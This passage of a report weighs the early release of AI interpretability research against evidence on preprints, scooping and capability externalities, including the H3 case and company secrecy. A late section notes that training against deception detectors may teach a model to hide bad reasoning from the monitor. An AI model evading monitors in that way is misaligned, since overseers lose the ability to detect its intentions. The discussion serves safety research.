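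The survey relies on researchers' own accounts, and it can't show that competition causes secrecy, because competitive fields differ from others in many ways. It also covers university researchers rather than company teams. In *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers*, 651 respondents ranked the influences on the decision to post a preprint, putting the lead author first, journal policy second and the employer last. A company that owns the model under study presumably has much more say in that decision than a university.

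*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once. A third were moderately to very concerned that it would happen to their current work.

### How often an early version changes

The easiest way to compare a preprint with the published article is to measure how much their text differs. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) did this for arXiv papers and found very little difference, even between the earliest preprint and the journal's final text. This measure doesn't show whether the claims changed, because an author can rewrite every sentence without changing a claim or reverse the claim by moving one decimal point.

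In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) studied 184 papers that had appeared on bioRxiv or medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, and then in a journal by the end of April 2020. Slightly under half concerned COVID-19. Four people compared the abstract of each first preprint with the published one and rated every change in meaning, from a slightly softened conclusion to a contradiction.

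More than half of the abstracts changed only in ways that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion. Fewer had a distinct change in a main conclusion, and in one paper the new conclusion contradicted the old one. Measures of textual difference did not reliably show how much the conclusions had changed. Some abstracts with a major change had very few altered words, while others had a lot of text moved around with no change in meaning.

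*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared full papers instead of abstracts. It covered 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021, of which 119 had appeared in a journal by October 2022. The result for the main outcome changed in 33 of those 119, but usually only very slightly. For effects reported as odds ratios, for example, the journal figure was typically 1.01 times the preprint figure.

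The conclusion about whether the treatment worked changed in only two trials. In one, it went from no benefit to a benefit after the researchers changed their statistical method. In the other, it went from a benefit to none after the researchers found errors in their analysis and withdrew the preprint.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* reports a much higher rate of changed conclusions. It covers 139 studies that had more than one version, including successive versions of the same preprint. In 21 per cent of them, the results changed enough to matter, meaning the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or crossed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

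| Sample | Any meaningful change | Changed conclusion | What counted as a changed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 biomedical abstracts on other subjects | 64% | 7% | A distinct change in a main conclusion |
| 87 abstracts on COVID-19 | 76% | 17% | The same |
| 119 trials on COVID-19 | 55% | 2% | A switch between benefit and no benefit |
| 139 studies of COVID-19 interventions | 45% | 24% | A change in the abstract's conclusion |

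The conclusions changed in 2 to 24 per cent of cases, and much of that range probably comes from the different definitions in the last column. The 2 per cent is somewhat reassuring for a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works, but the higher figures matter more to someone who plans to quote a conclusion in detail. The samples are also small. The 7 per cent represents seven papers, so the true rate for such preprints could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent.

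These studies could compare only work that had a second version. When Brierley and colleagues collected their data, journals had published 3 per cent of the recent preprints on subjects other than COVID-19, so the sample consists of papers that were published unusually quickly. Bai and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size, trials with a low risk of bias reached journals at about three times the rate of those with a high risk, so the weakest trials were the most likely to be missing from the comparison.

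If all 33 trials without a journal article had reached the wrong conclusion, the share with a wrong or changed conclusion would be 35 out of 152, or 23 per cent instead of 2 per cent. That is surely far too pessimistic, since some of those trials were probably just slow to publish, but the comparison can't show the true share.

The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of peer review. Authors may revise a paper because of a colleague's comment or their own second thoughts, and some post the preprint only after a journal has reviewed it. A conclusion that stays the same can also be wrong. If the authors and referees all miss an error, it will appear in both versions and the paper will count as unchanged.

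Lab notes are probably much less stable than preprints, because their authors release them before finishing the work. Anthropic's team, for example, recommended ghost grads but no longer needed them two months later. Many notes also never lead to a paper, so a study of this kind would leave them out.

### Preprints in machine learning

Evidence on machine learning is scarcer and mostly concerns whether papers reach a reviewed venue or how much their text changes. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) tracked computer science preprints posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017. It found that 66 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title and 11 per cent under a different one. The remaining 23 per cent were not necessarily bad, since their authors may never have submitted them.

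*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compares first drafts with final versions of papers from EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing. The dataset has 2,054 submissions. Papers with low to middling initial scores tended to change the most in length, especially those that averaged between 2 and 3. Referees may have asked for more work on weaker papers, but an author can add three pages of experiments without changing the conclusion. Measuring how often conclusions change would require reading the papers, as the biomedical researchers did.

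The number of papers withdrawn for serious errors gives a minimum for the number that contain them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses a collection of papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv by September 2024. The largest category contains 6,018 papers whose withdrawal comments pointed to critical errors such as flawed experiments, incorrect analyses or broken proofs. arXiv already held 1.2 million papers in 2018, so this is well under 1 per cent of the total.

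The real error rate must be higher, because this count includes only errors that someone noticed and the authors acknowledged. Many of the comments were also too vague to help anyone who had relied on the paper. The researchers kept the 1,225 cases in which the authors clearly specified the error. Anthropic's banners on its superseded notes are more useful than a comment that a paper contains "some mistakes".

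### Whether racing lowers quality

Heesen argued that credit for being first pushes scientists to rush. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein tested a similar prediction in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They expected the most important projects to attract the most competitors, and therefore to be the most rushed and the worst executed.

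Structural biology is unusually well suited to this test. Its researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that groups similar structures and records dates, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had been working on the same molecule at the same time. The database also scores each structure's quality by objective measures, such as resolution, which depends on how much detail the experimental data can show.

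Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting its eventual citations from facts a researcher would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure was worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

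But important proteins might be harder to study. Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, which made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive US government money to work out a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about publication, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 per cent of other researchers' structures. Quality fell less with potential for these groups than for other researchers, whereas it should have fallen equally for both if difficulty were the whole explanation.

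This is good evidence that competition matters, though the groups may differ in ways the data don't capture. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. When researchers believed a project was very competitive, they chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The experiment avoids the problem of difficulty, but researchers may behave differently in a laboratory than in a survey. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* describes an experiment in which competition led people to gather less information in a simplified research task.

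Other researchers eventually made up most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again, which usually takes a new experiment. Assuming a typical structure costs about $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. With a wider range of cost assumptions, the range is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. These figures exclude any benefit to other scientists of having a rough structure a couple of months sooner, which is the main argument for releasing a result early.

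A biologist who uses a rough structure can look up its resolution and decide whether it is good enough. Interpretability results have no such score, so readers can't easily tell whether a team rushed its work. It's unclear whether early notes would reduce the pressure to rush. A team that has posted a note may feel free to take its time over the paper, or it may rush the note instead.

### What it costs to be scooped

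How much scientists should worry about a rival depends on how much they lose by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this loss with the same database. Scientists usually deposit a structure shortly after submitting a paper, and the database then keeps it hidden for two to six months, until about the time of publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either becomes public, each must have finished independently. The study counts the team whose structure becomes public first as the winner.

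Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published at all. Much of the citation gap came from the choice of journal, since among papers in the same journal the gap was only 4 per cent.

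In the formal models, the loser of a stage usually gets no credit for it. In these races, the losing paper got about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Researchers expected something much closer to the models, as Hill and Stein found when they surveyed 822 authors:

| | Researchers' estimate | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
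| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the resulting citation loss gives an average expected loss of about 16 per cent using the estimates of structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, but about 0.6 per cent using the database. Researchers may therefore be more secretive than their own interests require. Eighty per cent of those surveyed rarely or never circulated preprints or working papers before journal publication. Most teams that lost a race were surprised near the end, when it was too late to work on something else.

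Newer scientists and obscure laboratories have more reason to worry about being beaten to publication. After losing a race, newer scientists received 34 per cent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16 per cent fewer for experienced ones. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. If interpretability is similar, a small group could publish before Anthropic and still get less than half the citations.

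Hill and Stein could not assign winners at random, but they found that the outcomes were hard to predict, so better teams probably don't explain most of the gap. Their main estimates also apply only to teams that had already finished. Teams scooped after their first experiments but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to go from data collection to deposit than teams scooped later. The teams scooped earlier often added structures or more analysis of the protein's function, and some used the winner's findings, which helped offset the penalty.

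The penalty for publishing second could be smaller in interpretability, because two groups rarely produce the same result. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper mostly confirms the first. But the two sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023 studied different models, so neither made the other redundant.

A preprint can also protect its authors by putting a public date on their claim. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that about 2 per cent of respondents to a bioRxiv survey felt they had lost priority or their choice of journal by posting a preprint. The rate is low, but the people most afraid of being scooped may never have posted a preprint.

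## The argument that some interpretability findings should be held back

Some interpretability researchers withhold results because they worry about capability externalities, meaning the unintended help that safety research gives to building more powerful AI. This is a less selfish reason than the usual one among scientists, which is to protect their own credit.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argue in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that the decision to publish a finding should depend on how much it advances alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) relative to capabilities. They would publish low-risk work widely, but would first show a few trusted people and organisations anything that could greatly improve capabilities.

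In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) says he wants interpretability research to grow. He guesses that the field isn't yet close to findings that would significantly improve AI capabilities. But he expects researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they understand networks well enough to make AI safe, and thinks they will need to work in private by then. He would like people from different organisations to form a network, share freely within it, and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

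Anyone who wants to hold back a particular finding has to believe four things about it:

- Understanding networks in this way helps people build stronger ones.
- The people who build stronger networks will read the finding and use it.
- They would not soon have found it themselves.
- The harm is greater than the gain to safety.

### Whether understanding leads to stronger models

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways this could happen. An attempt to make a network more readable might also make it more capable. A finding might inspire someone to try a new design. Or a good interpretability tool might show developers sooner whether training had worked, letting them improve a model faster. In 2023 they knew of no case of the first kind. They also thought that most progress in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of any network. Stephen Casper,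 one of several researchers whose opinions they published, added that methods for making networks more interpretable tend to make them worse at their task.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is much more positive about how analysis has affected models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's outputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Researchers studying how transformers track word order found better ways to do it, which helped today's models read very long texts. Potts was defending interpretability against people who think it useless, so he counts these improvements as benefits and asks for more of them.

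Someone worried that interpretability research advances capabilities could also cite Potts's list as evidence of danger. But Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis of how models learn and behave, which engineers would do anyway. Few of his examples resemble the notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind release early.

The small number of recorded harms may also be a poor predictor of future harm. Another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, named only as Lucius, thought interpretability had not helped capabilities because it was still very bad. He thought that making AI safe probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise suspect that a finding's usefulness for safety grows in proportion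 to its usefulness for capabilities, so a finding too weak to be dangerous would also do little for safety. The linear probes that Google DeepMind tested are a partial counterexample, since they worked very well without any deep theory of the network.

### The H3 architecture

The most frequently cited case is induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

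In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this research in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve the state space model, a rival to the transformer. A transformer's attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model updates a running summary with each token, so its computation only slightly more than doubles. But state space models were worse at language than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

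They tested small models on two artificial tasks related to induction heads. In the first, the model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the second, associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 to supply what they lacked:

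output = Q · D(S(K) · V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, as in attention. S keeps recent tokens, and D can store information for the rest of the text. When the previous token was "a", the product S(K) · V passes the current token, "2", to D. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the stored "2".

Fu and colleagues then trained larger models on web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token.

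| Model | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Keeping two attention layers and using H3 for the rest lowered perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's. This hybrid also generated text 2.4 times as fast.

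The link to interpretability is therefore real. Fu and colleagues used a finding about transformers to diagnose a weakness in another kind of model and fix it. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that the researchers who wrote two recent capability papers had confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation. The researchers who developed Hyena, a later design that builds on H3, also credited the induction-heads work.

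*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but predicts that neither H3 nor Hyena will bring powerful AI much closer. Chan replied in a comment that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind, because people had credited interpretability for advances before, and as far as he knew none of those advances had lasted as models grew. He also recognized that this record offers limited reassurance, since very few capability advances of any kind last and a single success could have a large effect.

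The hybrid results give another reason for doubt. Fu and colleagues also tested a GSS model with two attention layers. GSS alone did little better than guessing on the induction task, yet this hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 higher than the H3 hybrid's. The new H3 layer made a big difference on its own, but in the best models most of the gain seems to have come from mixing two kinds of layer.

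They might also have found the design without Anthropic's 2022 induction-heads paper, though there is no way to test this. They credited associative recall to a different work, and the structure of the layer to linear attention, an existing shortcut for computing attention.

### Influence that is hard to trace

Interpretability's influence on H3 is easy to discuss because the paper states it, but other influence may leave no citation. In the comments on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), one commenter claimed that nobody had yet used interpretability to contribute majorly to capabilities in a way that would not have happened otherwise. Another said he would have bet against this, because Chris Olah's work had shaped how many people think about deep learning. He compared Olah's work to a good algebra textbook, which improves research even though no one can point to the result.

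Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had already tried to turn this disagreement into a bet. One offered even odds that if good engineers were asked for the ten best things to read to get better at their job, none of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most mentioned. The other would take the opposite side only at two-to-one odds in his favour, because the top ten is a high bar. A survey could settle the bet, but engineers may recommend an essay because it is well written and never use it to improve a model.

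Demand for such ideas could also grow. A commenter on Soares's post passed on the suggestion that as models get larger, tinkering with designs will become too expensive and developers will look to interpretability for guidance. This is plausible, though developers can still tinker with small models first, as Fu and colleagues did.

### Weighing harm against safety

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw no need for special caution about interpretability. He argued that publishing helped interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. He thought a physicist who suspects that a particular result could lead to a bomb should keep quiet, but that it would be pointless to stop publishing physics because some of it might lead to one. Another commenter replied that not everyone who worked on nuclear fission had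 been working on weapons either.

Others use the same headcount to reach the opposite conclusion. In the discussion of H3, a commenter argued that alignment is harder than capabilities and has fewer people working on it, so any general finding will mostly be used for capabilities. He preferred research aimed narrowly at the values of AI systems. Someone replied that one workable idea could help enormously with a hard problem nobody knows how to solve, whereas an easy problem may already have many solutions, so another adds little. The case for holding back a finding therefore depends on how much it would add to alignment and to capabilities, as well as on how many people work on each.

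The gain to safety is uncertain too. Potts is hopeful about it in the long run but, as of August 2025, could not name a success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings will probably account for most of the effect, good or bad. If one note in a hundred did great harm, a team that published 20 notes at random would still have an 82 per cent chance of causing no great harm, so publishing 20 notes safely is weak evidence that the next one is safe. The same reasoning applies to benefits, and a rule strict enough to stop the one dangerous note might also stop the most useful one.

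### What changes when the release is early

The argument so far applies equally to finished papers, such as the induction-heads work. Early release gives authors less time to consider how others might use a finding, and they usually understand it less well, but safety researchers get it months sooner. Wrongly holding back a finding is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because the team can still publish it later.

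Extra time is useful only if the authors would learn something from it. Hobbhahn and Chan offer a rough guide to risk that takes minutes to apply. They rank fundamental insights into how networks work as the riskiest, followed by methods for detecting things inside a model, while another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk. Most early notes contain training tips, replications or failures, and would pass this check. Hobbhahn and Chan also considered a sparse coding method for superposition less likely to help capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers, so the early SAE notes would probably have passed too.

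A few months may not be enough for the harder cases. One commenter expected that people would often learn which side a finding had helped only years after publication. An internal reviewer at Anthropic in 2022 would have needed unusual foresight to predict that a study of attention heads would help someone design a model with less attention.

A team that is still worried about a finding has four options:

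| Option | Who can use the finding for safety | Who can use it for capabilities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Everyone | Everyone | The team can't reverse it |
| Share with a trusted circle | Members of the circle | Members who break their promise, and anyone they tell | Outsiders can't check or build on it |
| Delay | The team, then everyone | The team's own company, then everyone | Outside safety researchers lose the same time |
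| Withhold | The team | The team's own company, and anyone who finds it independently | Nobody outside can check it |

The value of delaying or withholding a finding depends heavily on how soon others would make it themselves. If a rival company would make it in six months, a six-month delay holds that company back as long as permanent secrecy would. After that, secrecy hurts only the people who still don't know about the finding, who may include most safety researchers if the rival also keeps it secret.

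Soares favours some version of the trusted circle, as do Hobbhahn and Chan, because it is the only option that gives safety researchers in other organisations a head start. It is also the hardest to organise. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that such circles usually leave out people new to the field. One supporter of secrecy, asked how results could be shared beyond a single organisation, admitted that he mostly meant keeping them within one research group. A commenter on Soares's post suggested confidentiality agreements, central lists of trustworthy people and a forum off the public internet, and accepted that research would slow down.

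The largest interpretability team is at Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. Commenters disagreed about whether the team would feel pressure to help the rest of the company. But even researchers with no such aim could not easily promise that their employer would never use their findings. A group that shared findings privately would have to either trust Anthropic not to use them or exclude its team and lose much of the field's best work.

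Secrecy would also remove some of the checks on early results. A stranger found the error in Joseph Bloom's ghost grads code within a day. Another commenter on Soares's post argued more broadly that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

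Neel Nanda, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan also published, thought that research too dangerous to publish was mostly not worth doing. He wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but not to worry about every indirect effect. He especially wanted to reassure beginners, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough. His advice is probably the most practical for early notes, because it moves the decision to the start of a project, when nobody is waiting for the result.

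### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Companies have delayed publication, but mainly to protect their business. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues before they can publish. Some papers are never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind's interpretability team still published its change of direction in December 2025.

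A policy of withholding research for competitive advantage might keep a dangerous finding from being published by accident, but it can also suppress an embarrassing one. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work showing its own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety researchers would want to see both. Outsiders who hear only that a company has withheld a paper can't tell whether the finding was dangerous or embarrassing.

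Goodfire, an interpretability company, has openly taken the opposite approach. Its *Intentional design* proposes guiding a model's training by understanding what the model is learning. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire researchers, describes a first demonstration that used probes and reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, or false statements made up by the model. A model that hallucinates less is safer and also sells better, so it is hard to say which side of Hobbhahn and Chan's balance this work belongs on.

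It also raises a danger that they had considered less important than capability gains. If researchers publish their methods for detecting deception, developers may train models to pass those tests. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* makes a similar objection to Goodfire's plan. If you penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, it may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. A commenter on the post replies that Goodfire seems instead to split the training signal into meaningful parts and choose which to apply, but leaves open whether this avoids the problem. Publishing a detector early lets other researchers find its faults sooner, but it also gives developers more time to train against it.

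Goodfire has tried restricted sharing on a small scale. Its *Our approach to safety* says that safety researchers can ask for access to study the features the company filters, and that the company evaluates each request. This is manageable for features on a company's own servers, but a research idea is much harder to control because anyone who has read it can use it without asking again.
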